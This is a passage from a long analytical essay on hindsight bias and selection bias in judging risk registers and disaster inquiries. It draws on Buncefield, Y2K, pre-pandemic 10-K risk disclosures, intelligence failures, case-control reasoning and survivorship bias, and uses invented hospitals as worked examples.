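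Booth's main example is the explosion itself. Before Buncefield, he writes, the large oil companies and the regulator believed that the worst result of an overflow would be a fire inside the bund, the wall built around a tank to contain spills. The official investigation board reported in 2008 that a major explosion had not been considered "realistically credible". The prosecution nevertheless argued that Total should have foreseen one.

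Booth has a good case on this point because he can show what the industry and its regulator believed beforehand. A register that left out such an explosion would have matched the expert opinion of its time. But even if the company was right to leave out the explosion, that doesn't excuse neglecting the overflow that caused it. The gauge had failed so often that the control-room supervisors kept calling out engineers to repair it. Booth also concedes that official guidance seems to have classed an overflow as a major accident hazard, even if a fire was the worst outcome anyone could foresee.

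One reader of Booth's article replied that the accusation of hindsight bias can itself be biased, and that anyone who makes it should explain how the bias arose. This demand is reasonable, because otherwise every organisation that ignored a warning could dismiss its critics by pointing out that they know the outcome.

The dispute also affects what other companies learn. According to Booth, the prosecution argued that auditors had criticised the depot's safety systems and that the companies hadn't taken the criticism seriously. The lesson from that version is to act on audits. Booth maintains that the audits were generally positive, that managers did act on them, and that the auditors hadn't looked closely enough at daily operations. If Booth is right, a company that followed its audits could still have the same accident.

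### Reconstructing what made sense

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that investigators should treat human error as a symptom of trouble in the wider system. They do this by reconstructing the situation as it looked to the people in it and asking why their actions made sense to them. Booth quotes a similar rule from the safety professor Andrew Hale, who keeps analysing the data until he feels he would have made the same decision.

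At Buncefield, for example, the night supervisor had no particular reason to worry about the tank that overflowed, given what he knew. The day shift's log indicated that a slow pipeline was filling it, the alarm hadn't sounded, and nobody knew that the backup switch was useless. He also had plenty of other work. An investigator who starts from the explosion sees a man who failed to check a tank that was about to overflow, but it is more useful to ask why the log was wrong.

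Hale's rule goes too far if investigators take it literally, because they could never conclude that a decision was bad. At Denby, an investigator might discover that the estates team had lost two people that winter and that the flood map was in the office of a manager who had left. That would explain why nobody acted on the map, but leaving the flood off the register could still have been unreasonable, since the team had the map and a competent hospital would have used it.

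Another objection is that finding fault is part of an inquiry's task. Goodwin and colleagues list accountability and blame among the functions of inquiries, along with establishing the facts and restoring public confidence. British inquiries have no power to determine civil or criminal liability, but they may name the people who contributed to a disaster, so they can hardly avoid blaming someone. In one study that Goodwin and colleagues reviewed, participants placed significant value on a public inquiry as a place for accountability and justice.

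This is a good argument against investigations that refuse to judge anyone, but it doesn't support judging people by what they learned afterwards. Bereaved families have a strong interest in knowing who ignored a real warning, which is harder to tell when an inquiry also condemns people who had no warning.

### Warnings, alternatives and timing

Hidden's reminder to himself was a kind of warning, and warnings about hindsight have not worked well in experiments. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, almost the same share of students blamed the city whether or not the judge cautioned them about hindsight. Von der Beck cites a 1977 study in which Fischhoff told people about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

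Asking people to consider other outcomes has worked better. Von der Beck cites several experiments in which this reduced hindsight bias, apparently because it reminded people how uncertain things had been. But the judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's study also asked people to do this, and it did not reduce the bias. *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* suggests that the size of the bias depends on how easily the known outcome and its alternatives come to mind, which may explain why the judge's request failed. People who struggle to imagine a different outcome may conclude that none was possible.

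A specific alternative may therefore be more useful than a general instruction. One member of the Denby inquiry could use the hospital's files to write a few pages about a generator fire that never happened, as if it had. If those pages made the fire look as predictable as the flood, the panel would have a reason to doubt its account of the flood. If the files contained no evidence about fire comparable to the flood map, the criticism of Denby would be stronger.

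The timing of the remedy matters too. In *Debiasing media articles*, Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021) asked 164 people to write about a dam and gave some of them strategies for reducing hindsight bias. When writers received the strategies before they began, their own judgements were less biased, and so were their articles, according to ten raters who didn't know who had received what. Using the strategies to encourage writers to revise a finished article had no effect. The experiment was small enough to miss a modest benefit from revision, but the result makes sense because the author of a finished draft has already chosen and ordered the facts. It is therefore probably too late for an inquiry to start checking for hindsight bias during its final edit.

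Booth recommends structured methods such as fault tree analysis, in which investigators start from the accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. This can stop them from settling on the first cause they find. But because the analysis starts from the outcome, it can't show how likely the accident looked beforehand.

He also suggests reviewing new precautions about a year after a disaster, when people are calmer, and removing any that seem excessive. That may correct for fear, but time alone doesn't seem to remove hindsight bias. Von der Beck describes a study of the O.J. Simpson murder trial in which people's estimates of how likely an acquittal had been were undistorted two days after the verdict. A week later, the same people's estimates were significantly higher.

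### Reviewers who don't know the outcome

Reviewers who don't know the outcome of a decision can't judge it with hindsight. The students at Duluth's planning hearing didn't know the outcome, and most of them favoured the decision that most of the trial students condemned. Lea and colleagues list hiding the patient's outcome among the strategies that researchers should develop and test in investigations, so the value of hiding it is still unproven in practice.

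Hiding the outcome of a famous disaster is difficult. Most British railway experts in 1989 would have recognised Clapham Junction from a description of the signal. Even with an obscure case, if the person preparing the file knows about the flood, they will probably fill it with flood maps. The reviewer would soon guess what happened, and a guess can distort their judgement as much as knowledge would. A fairer file would contain everything the estates team handled that year, and the reviewer would have to say which risks belonged on the register.

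Investigators who know the outcome might benefit from working with a file that leaves it out. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which 90 participants, mostly students, estimated the chances of different outcomes in short scenarios. When the text included the outcome and participants were asked to ignore it, they gave that outcome an average probability of 59%. When they then read the same text without the outcome and answered again, the average fell to 49%, close to the 50% given by people who had never seen the outcome.

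Part of the effect remained two weeks later, when participants who had finished with the version without the outcome gave an average of 54% and those who had finished with the version that included it gave 63%. However, the researchers had explained the bias to everyone at the start, and they think people adjust their answers to what a task seems to require. Some participants may have given a lower number because they knew how someone without hindsight was supposed to answer.

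### Dated records

Records made before an event don't change as people's memories do. Dated drafts of the Australian insulation risk register showed, almost to the hour, when the entry on installers' safety was removed. No witness could have recalled that time reliably years later.

Scientists use dated records in a similar way when they preregister a study, writing down their questions and planned analysis before seeing the results. Supporters have argued that this protects researchers from hindsight bias. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin reports on a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues tested this with 351 people presenting posters at conferences. They found no link between preregistering a study and how expected its results seemed afterwards (r = −.01). With that many people, the true correlation is unlikely to be far outside the range −0.1 to 0.1. Blank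 and colleagues suggest that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is.

This is a useful warning against assuming that a dated record changes how its author feels about the past. But presenters chose whether to preregister. If those who did had made more confident predictions, their results would have seemed more expected for good reason, which could hide a reduction in bias. A measure of how expected the results seemed afterwards also can't alone show how much the presenters had changed their minds. And a surprising poster creates less pressure to find a culprit than a fatal accident does.

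More importantly, an inquiry needs a dated record to check what people remember. Suppose Denby's head of estates wrote down her estimate of the flood risk in March but now misremembers it. The note may not correct her memory, but an investigator can use it to see that her memory is wrong. The study of poster presenters did not test whether records help other people in this way.

Old documents aren't a complete remedy either. In von der Beck's experiments, reading the earlier Fukushima article did not reduce the hindsight bias of people who already knew about the disaster. A record can also be incomplete or written defensively, especially if the writer expects an inquiry to read it.

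## Why are registers that rightly left out a risk never examined?

An inquiry starts because something has gone wrong. After the flood at Denby, the patients' families, the insurers and perhaps a prosecutor want to know why the generators were in the basement, and someone pays for lawyers and witnesses to find out. At Ashdown, the invented hospital that sensibly left an aircraft crash off its register, nothing happens. No one has suffered a loss, so no one asks for an explanation, and the hospital would struggle to justify paying for an inquiry.

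In years without a disaster, organisations mainly review the risks already in their registers, and an omission usually leaves no record to review. British departments propose national risks in writing, so a rejected proposal may still be on file. Many organisations probably keep no such file, and some risks were left out because nobody thought of them. A researcher who wanted to study risks that were left out and never materialised would have to work out what each register could have included.

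### Eighty disasters among 80,000 omissions

Suppose 1,000 organisations each leave 80 events off their registers, and each event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Of these 80,000 omissions, an average of eight end in disaster each year, or about 80 in ten years. Even if every disaster leads to an inquiry, investigators examine only about one omission in a thousand over those ten years.

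Whether the omissions were right depends on how much damage the events would do. Under the riverside hospital's threshold of £10,000 a year, a register can reasonably leave off a 1 in 10,000 event that would cost less than £100 million. If all the omitted events are of that kind, all 80 inquiries examine a sound decision followed by bad luck. Each can truthfully report that the register didn't mention the event. The investigators have no reason to visit the 920 or so organisations that had no disaster, although those organisations also left off 80 events each.

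An omission can be careless even if no disaster follows. In a variant of the example, each organisation makes 79 sound omissions and one careless one, which leaves out an event with a 1 in 100 chance each year. Over ten years, about 96 of the 1,000 careless omissions end in disaster, as do about 79 of the 79,000 sound ones. The other 904 careless omissions go unnoticed among nearly 79,000 uneventful sound ones. Like Carlow, which ignored its own flood map, these 904 organisations were lucky, and their boards may well take the quiet decade as proof that their registers are good.

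### Disasters that someone prevented

Registers that worked also go unexamined, because no disaster follows. Suppose a fifth hospital, Elmstead, lists the flood and spends £400,000 moving its generators upstairs. If the river rises, the basement floods but the lights stay on, so nobody holds an inquiry into why the register was useful. If the river never rises, the staff can't tell from experience whether they needed to spend the money.

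The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, led to a huge dispute of this kind. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900. People feared that power, banking and transport systems would fail together at midnight on 31 December 1999. Governments and companies worldwide spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion checking and repairing their systems, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), though Thomas warns that the estimate is poorly supported. Only scattered failures occurred.

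Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on Y2K, argues that the repairs prevented much worse. Engineers found many of the faults by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, the reactor's computers couldn't recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When the carmaker Chrysler did the same at one of its plants, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. Some faults escaped the checks and did harm. From January 2000, a program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Staff wrongly told women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

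Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. He had said so publicly in 1999, so he, like Thomas, was defending an earlier position. His main evidence is that those who did little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small businesses and schools made no preparations. In his view, waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

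Italy is a weaker comparison than it looks, because it is better evidence about spending half as much as the United States on Y2K than about doing nothing. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that a widely quoted figure of £1.6 million for the Italian government's spending covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating body. Thomas cites an estimate that Italy as a whole spent $2.5 billion in 1999. That was about $97 for each telephone line (a rough stand-in for the number of computer systems), compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela.

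Late starters may also have benefited from other people's work. Thomas reports that repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and that experts expected the price to pass $4, but better tools cut it to a few cents. Quiggin replies that shared tools can't explain why so little went wrong if the official account was right that engineers needed to check huge numbers of individual devices. He also asks why Australia didn't copy the countries that waited. That is a fair question about any one country, but not every country could have waited for another to develop the tools.

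Quiggin's argument from the events of 1999 depends less on Italy. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure, so Quiggin's best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero. This evidence made a general collapse unlikely, but it couldn't rule out a few serious failures. If there were going to be seven, each with an independent 35% chance of occurring in 1999, there was still a 5% chance that none would occur that year.

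The best evidence against the Y2K fears dates from before the deadline, so it could not have been influenced by hindsight. On 11 December 1999, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* on the faults that more than a hundred departments, institutes and colleges at Cambridge University had found in their own systems. None would have seriously harmed the university's operations if staff had ignored them until January. For example, if an electronic door system failed, someone could fit an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. But manufacturers had already supplied software repairs for the major scientific equipment, which they might not have done if their customers had been less worried. The findings also may not apply to banks or power companies.

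Anderson's earlier estimates show that Y2K could be worth listing on a register even if it later came to nothing. In July 1998 he put the chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than two days, at roughly 5%, and the chance of no measurable economic damage at 20%. A hospital that listed Y2K because of those figures made a reasonable decision, though the figures didn't necessarily justify every precaution, such as testing its microwave ovens.

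Quiggin and Thomas disagree mainly about non-critical systems, since Quiggin also favoured vigorous repairs where a failure would be intolerable. To settle that disagreement, someone would have had to compare repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, but Quiggin found that the official account of the programme was 17 pages long and didn't weigh costs against benefits. In the United States, the president's Y2K council admitted that it had little information about the country's 23 million small businesses. It also said that firms tend not to report faults they fix quickly, and that over 70% of companies in surveys had already had Y2K faults, almost all unknown to the public.

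Few people had a reason to examine whether the Y2K repairs had been needed. Managers who argued against repairs risked blame and lawsuits if anything broke, while those who overspent could say their work had prevented failures. In *Y2K*, looking back after 25 years, Quiggin expects the dispute never to be resolved. The people who made the repairs had predicted a quiet January because of their work, and the sceptics had predicted one even without it, so the outcome changed few minds.

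### What 2,427 companies wrote before the pandemic

Covid-19 struck almost every organisation within a few months, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study omissions without waiting for inquiries to pick the cases. Roddel describes one such study in *Most firms neglected to include pandemic in annual risk assessments*. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, finance professors at the University of Notre Dame, published it in 2023. Public companies in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, and all but the smaller ones must include a section on the risks they face. Loughran and McDonald searched that section in the reports filed during 2018, when nobody could have known about Covid-19.

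Unlike a risk register, a 10-K doesn't score risks or assign them owners. Companies write it partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. That motive should make omissions rarer, since mentioning a risk takes only a sentence and can help in court. The retailer Sears Hometown used 11,844 words to describe its risks, and Southwest Airlines listed fires, floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, war and computer viruses, among others, but neither company mentioned a pandemic.

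Loughran and McDonald searched for 18 terms, including "pandemic", "epidemic", "SARS", "avian flu" and "health concerns". They left out healthcare and drug companies, which would use such words to describe their ordinary business. Of the remaining 2,427 filings, 509 (21%) contained at least one of the terms, and 12.6% contained the word "pandemic". The four companies that used the terms most often did business mainly in Asia, where people had more experience of such outbreaks. The insurer CNO Financial used "pandemic" more than any other company, but only in two paragraphs that acknowledged the possibility without giving specifics.

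Loughran and McDonald then tested whether the industries with the most to lose had given the most warnings. For each industry, they compared the percentage of companies that used a pandemic term with the companies' average stock return between 3 February and 23 March 2020. If managers had understood their exposure, industries with more mentions should have had lower returns, giving a strong negative correlation. It was slightly positive, at 0.137. With about 44 industries, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.17 and 0.42, so the result counts against a strong negative relationship but not a weak one.

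| Industry | Companies using a pandemic term in 2018 | Shares in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 68% | Among the smallest losses |
| Candy and soda | 50% | Among the smallest losses |
| Oil | Under 6% | Largest loss, nearly 60% |

The oil industry is a poor test of foresight about disease because a price war added to its losses. During those same weeks, Saudi Arabia and Russia began the price war after failing to agree on production cuts, and the price of oil collapsed. The pandemic had reduced demand and helped to cause the quarrel, but to predict the losses, an oil executive in 2018 would have needed to foresee the quarrel too. Oil had few mentions and the worst losses, so it pushed the correlation upwards.

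The search terms may also have distorted the result. A soft-drink maker that wrote about "health concerns" may have meant sugar, and "epidemic" can refer to obesity. Counting such phrases as warnings of a pandemic would make food and drink companies look more alert to infection than they were. Since their shares held up well, this too would raise the correlation.

Comparisons between companies are somewhat more favourable. KLU's *COVID-19 Paper*, a summary from a university in Hamburg, reports on a separate analysis of more than 3,400 annual reports filed in 2019. It found that a similar proportion of American companies, 19%, had warned of a pandemic. During the crisis, those companies' share prices fell further on bad news and rose more on good news. The companies may have been more exposed to the pandemic, or their warnings may have led investors to treat them as if they were.

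A company can also describe its exposure without naming the cause. In *Firm-Level Risk Exposures and Stock Returns in the Wake of COVID-19*, Davis, Hansen and Seminario-Amez used the whole risk section of pre-pandemic 10-Ks to explain how share prices reacted to the virus. Bad news about Covid-19 lowered the share prices of companies whose filings showed high exposure to travel, traditional shops, aircraft production or energy supply. An airline that warned of a collapse in travel therefore gave investors useful information, even if it hadn't thought of a virus.

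### Is "they should have mentioned it" hindsight?

Loughran and McDonald conclude that more than 21% of companies should have mentioned a pandemic. McDonald, quoted by Roddel, concedes that "hindsight makes things obvious" but still thinks managers should have known better. He points out that companies listed other unlikely events, such as earthquakes and volcanoes, even though the warnings about pandemics were stronger.

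Much of his evidence does predate the event. The World Health Organization had warned of a pandemic, as had Bill Gates in a widely watched 2015 talk, and the influenza of 1918 had shown how bad one could be. Listing a risk takes little effort, so it is reasonable to say that a hotel chain or an airline should have listed a pandemic in 2018.

The criticism that managers misjudged their exposure depends more on hindsight. The average American company lost about 38% of its value in those seven weeks, largely because governments and frightened customers shut down much of the economy. The most recent pandemic, the H1N1 influenza of 2009, had killed about 12,500 Americans without causing a similar shutdown. A manager who used it as a guide would have expected a much milder shock, and it's hard to call that careless.

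The study also has a selection problem that its large sample doesn't remove. Loughran and McDonald didn't choose the companies by their losses, but they chose the risk because it had happened. Experts in 2018 were also warning about other dangers, some of which haven't occurred, and nobody has had the same reason to count how many companies failed to mention those. A fairer test would start with a list of prominent warnings published before 2018 and count how many companies mentioned each one. If companies neglected pandemics more than other dangers that experts considered equally serious, the criticism would be much stronger. If they mentioned most such dangers about a fifth of the time, the pandemic figure would reflect how companies generally write these sections.

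### Surprise attacks and the warnings that came to nothing

Scholars of military intelligence have argued over the same difficulty since at least 1962, when Wohlstetter, the historian whom Fischhoff quotes, published her study of Pearl Harbor. Signals of the Japanese attack were easy to pick out afterwards, such as an American destroyer's discovery of a Japanese submarine in the harbour that morning. According to a Hoover Institution summary, Wohlstetter found that conflicting information, or "noise", had hidden such signals beforehand, and that earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive to warnings. An investigator who collects only the signals would miss both causes. To see how a warning looked at the time, she also needs the warnings that came to nothing, which nobody has a reason to collect.

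*Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) argues that better organisation can't eliminate intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Betts repeats a story about a British official who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues predicted war every year, and he denied it each time. He said he had been wrong only twice. His denials were right in about 96% of those years but useless in the two that mattered most. An inquiry into either mistake would have found colleagues who had warned him, but might have missed that they gave the same warning every year.

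Betts also notes that a warning can defeat itself. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because surprise is no longer possible, the prediction looks wrong and the analysts lose credibility. Like the engineers who repaired computers before 2000, they have no disaster to point to. Real false alarms also reduce credibility. Israeli commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was right in October but found it harder to persuade his colleagues because nothing had happened in May.

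In an episode of War Room, the US Army War College's podcast, Betts discusses how thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, makes a related point about the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war. The inquiry committee said it hadn't relied on hindsight, but Jervis replies that the whole exercise rested on it, since there would have been no inquiry if people hadn't agreed that the war had failed. Successes, he writes, "rarely call for detailed, let alone critical, scrutiny". If Iraq had turned out to have active weapons programmes, the intelligence agencies' same poor work would have looked like success, and few people would have cared that they had been too certain or had failed to examine their assumptions.

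Iraq also shows that an overrated risk can lead to an inquiry if acting on it does enough visible harm. Intelligence agencies had reported a danger that didn't exist, and people died in the war that followed. Y2K spending may have been wasteful, but it had no identifiable victims to demand an explanation.

Jervis worked mostly from failures. In a review of his book on intelligence, Lebovic notes that it draws mainly on two cases, the Iraqi weapons and the failure to predict the fall of the Shah of Iran. Some scholars have also studied successes. Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, covers both Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers foresaw the Japanese attack and commanders acted on the warning.

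## What can be learned from a sample that contains only failures?

Studying only failures, as Jervis mostly did, can still teach something, but the evidence often can't support the most tempting lesson. Suppose a regulator examines 20 firms that collapsed after events that were missing from their risk registers. She finds that 18 had copied their register from a standard template, so she advises other firms to stop using the template.

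### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The regulator knows that 90% of the failed firms used the template. A firm deciding whether to use it needs a different number, the chance that a firm with the template will fail. If we write the bar as "given", the regulator has measured P(template | failure), while the firm needs P(failure | template). Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(failure | template) = P(template | failure) × P(failure) ÷ P(template)

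A study of failures provides only the first term on the right. The other two terms are base rates, namely the share of all firms that fail and the share of all firms that use the template.

Suppose the 20 failures came from a population of 1,000 firms. The table shows three possibilities for the 980 survivors.

| Survivors that used the template | Failure rate with the template | Failure rate without it | Share of failed firms that used it |
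|---|---|---|---|
| 882 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) | 90% |
| 490 | 18 of 508 (3.5%) | 2 of 492 (0.4%) | 90% |
| 960 | 18 of 978 (1.8%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 90% |

If 882 survivors used the template, firms with and without it failed at the same rate. If 490 did, firms with the template failed almost nine times as often as firms without it. If 960 did, firms with the template failed about a fifth as often, and the regulator has advised firms to give up something that may protect them. Her report on the 20 failures would be the same in all three cases.

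Knowing the failure rates still wouldn't prove that the template caused any failures. Small firms might be more likely to copy a template because they can't afford risk staff, and also more likely to fail because they have less cash.

### What twenty survivors would add

The regulator could compare the 20 failures with 20 survivors picked at random, instead of reading all 980 survivors' registers. Epidemiologists call this design a case–control study. Among the failures, the odds that a firm used the template are 18 to 2, or 9. If half of all survivors used it, she would expect to find it at 10 of her 20, which gives odds of 10 to 10, or 1. Dividing 9 by 1 gives an odds ratio of 9. If 90% of survivors used the template, she would expect to find it at 18 of the 20, and the odds ratio would be 1.

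The odds ratio is also 9 in the whole population, where 490 survivors used the template and 490 didn't. The odds of failure were 18 to 490 with the template and 2 to 490 without it. Random sampling reduces both groups of survivors in the same proportion, so on average it doesn't change the ratio. When failures are rare, the odds ratio is also close to the ratio of the failure rates, which is about 8.7 here.

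The regulator can't estimate failure rates from her sample alone, because she chose to make half of it failures. In the sample, 18 of the 28 firms with the template failed, which is 64%, but the true rate is 3.5%. To calculate the true rates from the odds ratio, she also needs to know that 2% of all firms fail.

Her estimate would also be rough, since with these numbers the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.6 to 50. Adding survivors would narrow the interval only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just two failed firms without the template.

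The way she finds her survivors can distort her findings more than their small number does. IARC's *Selection bias and other miscellaneous biases*, a guide from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, explains that important bias arises when people's chance of joining a study depends on both the feature being studied and the outcome. In one of its examples, a study of opium use and bladder cancer, researchers could find a link that doesn't exist if opium users are reluctant to take part and cancer patients are more or less willing than other people.

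Registers could produce the same problem. Suppose 882 survivors used the template, which would mean that the template makes no difference. Suppose also that firms that wrote their own registers are proud of them and nine times as likely to let the regulator in. Her volunteers would then be split evenly between the two kinds of firm, and she would get an odds ratio of 9 for a harmless template. A low response rate doesn't necessarily have this effect. According to IARC, a study that only 40% of people agree to join can be almost unbiased if refusal is unrelated to both the feature and the outcome.

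### Did controlling workers make countries rich?

In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) examined what happens when political scientists select on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain. For example, scholars who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown so fast usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had tightly controlled workers and their unions during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy to grow, and they suggested reasons, such as that a disciplined workforce attracted foreign investors.

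These countries were successes, but the scholars reasoned as the regulator did. All their cases shared a feature and an outcome, and the scholars treated the feature as a cause of the outcome.

Geddes tested the idea on a wider set of countries. Using US government reports on human rights, she scored each country's labour repression from 1 (unions were free and strikes reasonably common) to 4 (for example, unions were illegal or the government controlled them completely). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, r² was 0.56, which means that a straight line based on repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world, where slow-growing countries repressed workers just as often as fast-growing ones, r² was 0.07 and the line sloped slightly downwards.

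Geddes argues that scholars would probably have reached a different conclusion from a more representative sample. She doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, since other differences between the countries could have hidden a real effect.

### When the accusation goes too far

*Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) agrees that selection bias is common and potentially serious, but argues that critics apply the label too freely. Collier and Mahoney doubt selection bias explains Geddes's result, because picking only extreme outcomes normally makes a real relationship look weaker, and the relationship in East Asia was stronger.

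Suppose an organisation's loss in a flood, in millions of pounds, equals a score for weak preparation (0 to 3) plus a score for bad luck (0 to 3), and that all 16 combinations are equally common. Each extra point of weakness then adds £1 million to the average loss. Now suppose that only losses of £4 million or more lead to an inquiry. Six combinations qualify. Among them, the average loss is £4 million for organisations with a weakness score of 1, £4.5 million for those with 2 and £5 million for those with 3, so each point seems to add only £500,000. Better-prepared organisations enter the sample only if they have very bad luck, which hides part of the benefit of preparation. In Collier and Mahoney's illustration, removing the lower outcomes reduces the slope of the line from 0.77 to 0.18.

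Collier and Mahoney suggest that Geddes may have got her result because she compared countries where growth worked differently, or misread some of them. In another of her tests, limited to countries at least as advanced as South Korea, r² was 0.01. Chile and Argentina counted heavily against the theory in that test because they combined harsh repression with slow growth. Collier and Mahoney suggest that strong labour movements had first contributed to economic crises there, and that repression and slow growth both followed. They think Geddes would have found a substantial positive correlation if she had classified these two countries and Uruguay in that way, and had included three Asian countries that seem to be missing from the test.

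That may justify the theory but not the original method, because Collier and Mahoney reach their view by arguing about countries outside the famous five, and they insist that slow-growing countries belong in the comparison.

They raise a similar objection to Geddes's test of Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. Skocpol had studied France, Russia and China, and argued that foreign military threats helped to set off their revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries that seemed to have the social conditions Skocpol described. She found eight defeats in war, and a revolution followed only one of them, Bolivia's in 1935, within about twenty years. But Skocpol had limited her theory to states that had never been colonies, so former Spanish colonies were a poor test of it. The same objection would apply if a regulator compared the risk registers of failed chemical plants with those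 of successful law firms.

The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba took the strictest position. They wrote that researchers can learn "nothing whatsoever" about the causes of an outcome from cases that all share it, and advised against such studies. Collier and Mahoney reject this advice. Studies of a single outcome can rule out some explanations and suggest new ones. If little is known about the outcome, looking closely at one or two cases may also be more useful than a broad comparison by researchers who don't yet know what to measure. The regulator, for instance, would hardly have thought to ask survivors about the template if she hadn't first read the failed firms' registers.

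Collier and Mahoney worry that researchers will find an unusual combination of causes in extreme cases and then apply it to ordinary ones. In the flood example, an organisation with a weakness score of 1 can lose £4 million only with the worst possible luck. An inquiry might accurately describe the freak sequence of events behind that loss. If other organisations then prepared mainly for freak sequences, they would neglect the ordinary weaknesses that add just as much to losses across the whole population.

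### Firms that disappear

Management writers often see too few failures, which is the opposite of the problem inquiries have. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that people can observe only the organisations that survived, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. As a result, a risky practice can look profitable even if it makes no difference to average performance.

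Suppose 100 cautious firms each make £2 million. Another 100 firms stake everything on one product. Half of them make £14 million each, and the other half lose £10 million each and close. Both groups average £2 million per firm. But a researcher who studies only the surviving firms finds 50 bold ones making £14 million and 100 cautious ones making £2 million, and may well conclude that the bold strategy is more profitable. According to Denrell, this bias toward survivors makes concentrating resources look better than spreading them, and uninformed, unreliable practices look better than informed, reliable ones.

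This bias could make thin risk registers look better than they are. Suppose firms that spend little on identifying and reducing risks make more money in quiet years but occasionally collapse. Investigators will criticise the thin registers they find at the firms that collapsed. Management writers will find thin registers at some of the most profitable firms and praise them for avoiding bureaucracy. Both groups can describe their cases accurately, but neither can tell a firm whether it should have a thin register. Combining their cases wouldn't give the regulator the comparison she needs, because the most profitable firms are not a random sample of survivors.

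In a 2004 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Denrell observes that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly. These labels can hide that the behaviour was the same in both cases. This outcome bias helps a faulty comparison persist.

### What failures can show on their own

A single case can prove that an event is possible. After Buncefield, no one could leave a major explosion off a petrol depot's register on the grounds that it couldn't happen. They might still have left it off because it was too rare, and one case is much weaker evidence of how rare such explosions are.

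Suppose one expert puts the chance of an aircraft hitting a given hospital's generators at one in a million a year, and another puts it at one in 10,000. If they had picked one hospital and one year in advance and a crash had followed, it would have been 100 times as likely on the second estimate. But investigators noticed Birchwood, the invented hospital that lost its generators to an aircraft, because of its crash. If they would have noticed a crash at any of 10,000 hospitals over a century, there were a million chances for one to occur. The probability of at least one crash was then about 63% on the first estimate and almost 100% on the second, so knowing only that at least one crash happened favours the second by only about 1.6 to 1. Counting all the crashes would be much more informative, because the first expert expects about one and the second about 100. To do that, investigators would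 need to know about the hospitals that escaped.

Failures can also disprove the claim that a safeguard is sufficient. Britain had listed new infectious diseases and still suffered enormously from Covid-19, so listing a risk is not enough to prevent serious harm, though it could still help. Suppose floods cut the power at 20 of 100 hospitals that left flooding off their registers, and at 2 of 100 similar hospitals that listed it. The rate of power failures would be 90% lower at the hospitals that listed flooding. Yet an inquiry at either of the two that lost power could truthfully report that the register had not prevented the disaster.

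The British example also shows that disasters can strike organisations that had the risk on their registers, so leaving it off isn't a necessary condition for disaster. Similarly, two of the regulator's 20 firms failed without using the template, so using it isn't necessary for failure. This way of eliminating explanations comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, whose "method of agreement" keeps only the factors that all cases of an outcome share.

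Conditions that survive this elimination need not matter. If all 20 failed firms had used the template, it would have remained a candidate, but so would anything else they all had, such as a bank account. That result would also be compatible with up to about 14% of such failures happening to firms without the template. The test also requires investigators to define each condition in advance. Otherwise, "They ignored a warning" will rarely be eliminated, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find a document in a large organisation's files to call a warning.

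A sample of failures can't disprove the claim that a feature is sufficient for disaster. To refute "firms that copy their registers always collapse", someone has to find a firm that copied its register and survived.

### Following the steps inside one case

A detailed investigation can also show how one thing led to another in a particular case. Political scientists call this method process tracing. They break a proposed explanation into steps and look for evidence of each step in the case records.

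Listing flooding on the risk register would have kept the power on at Denby, the hospital that ignored its own flood map, only if the entry had reached the board, the board had paid £400,000 to move the generators, builders had finished before the river rose, and the generators had worked in their new position. An investigator can check some of these steps. It becomes more plausible that listing the risk would have kept the power on if the minutes show that the board approved similar spending for other listed risks. If they show that the board refused to pay for three equally serious risks on the register, the omission probably made no difference, and the lesson should be about the board's spending decisions.

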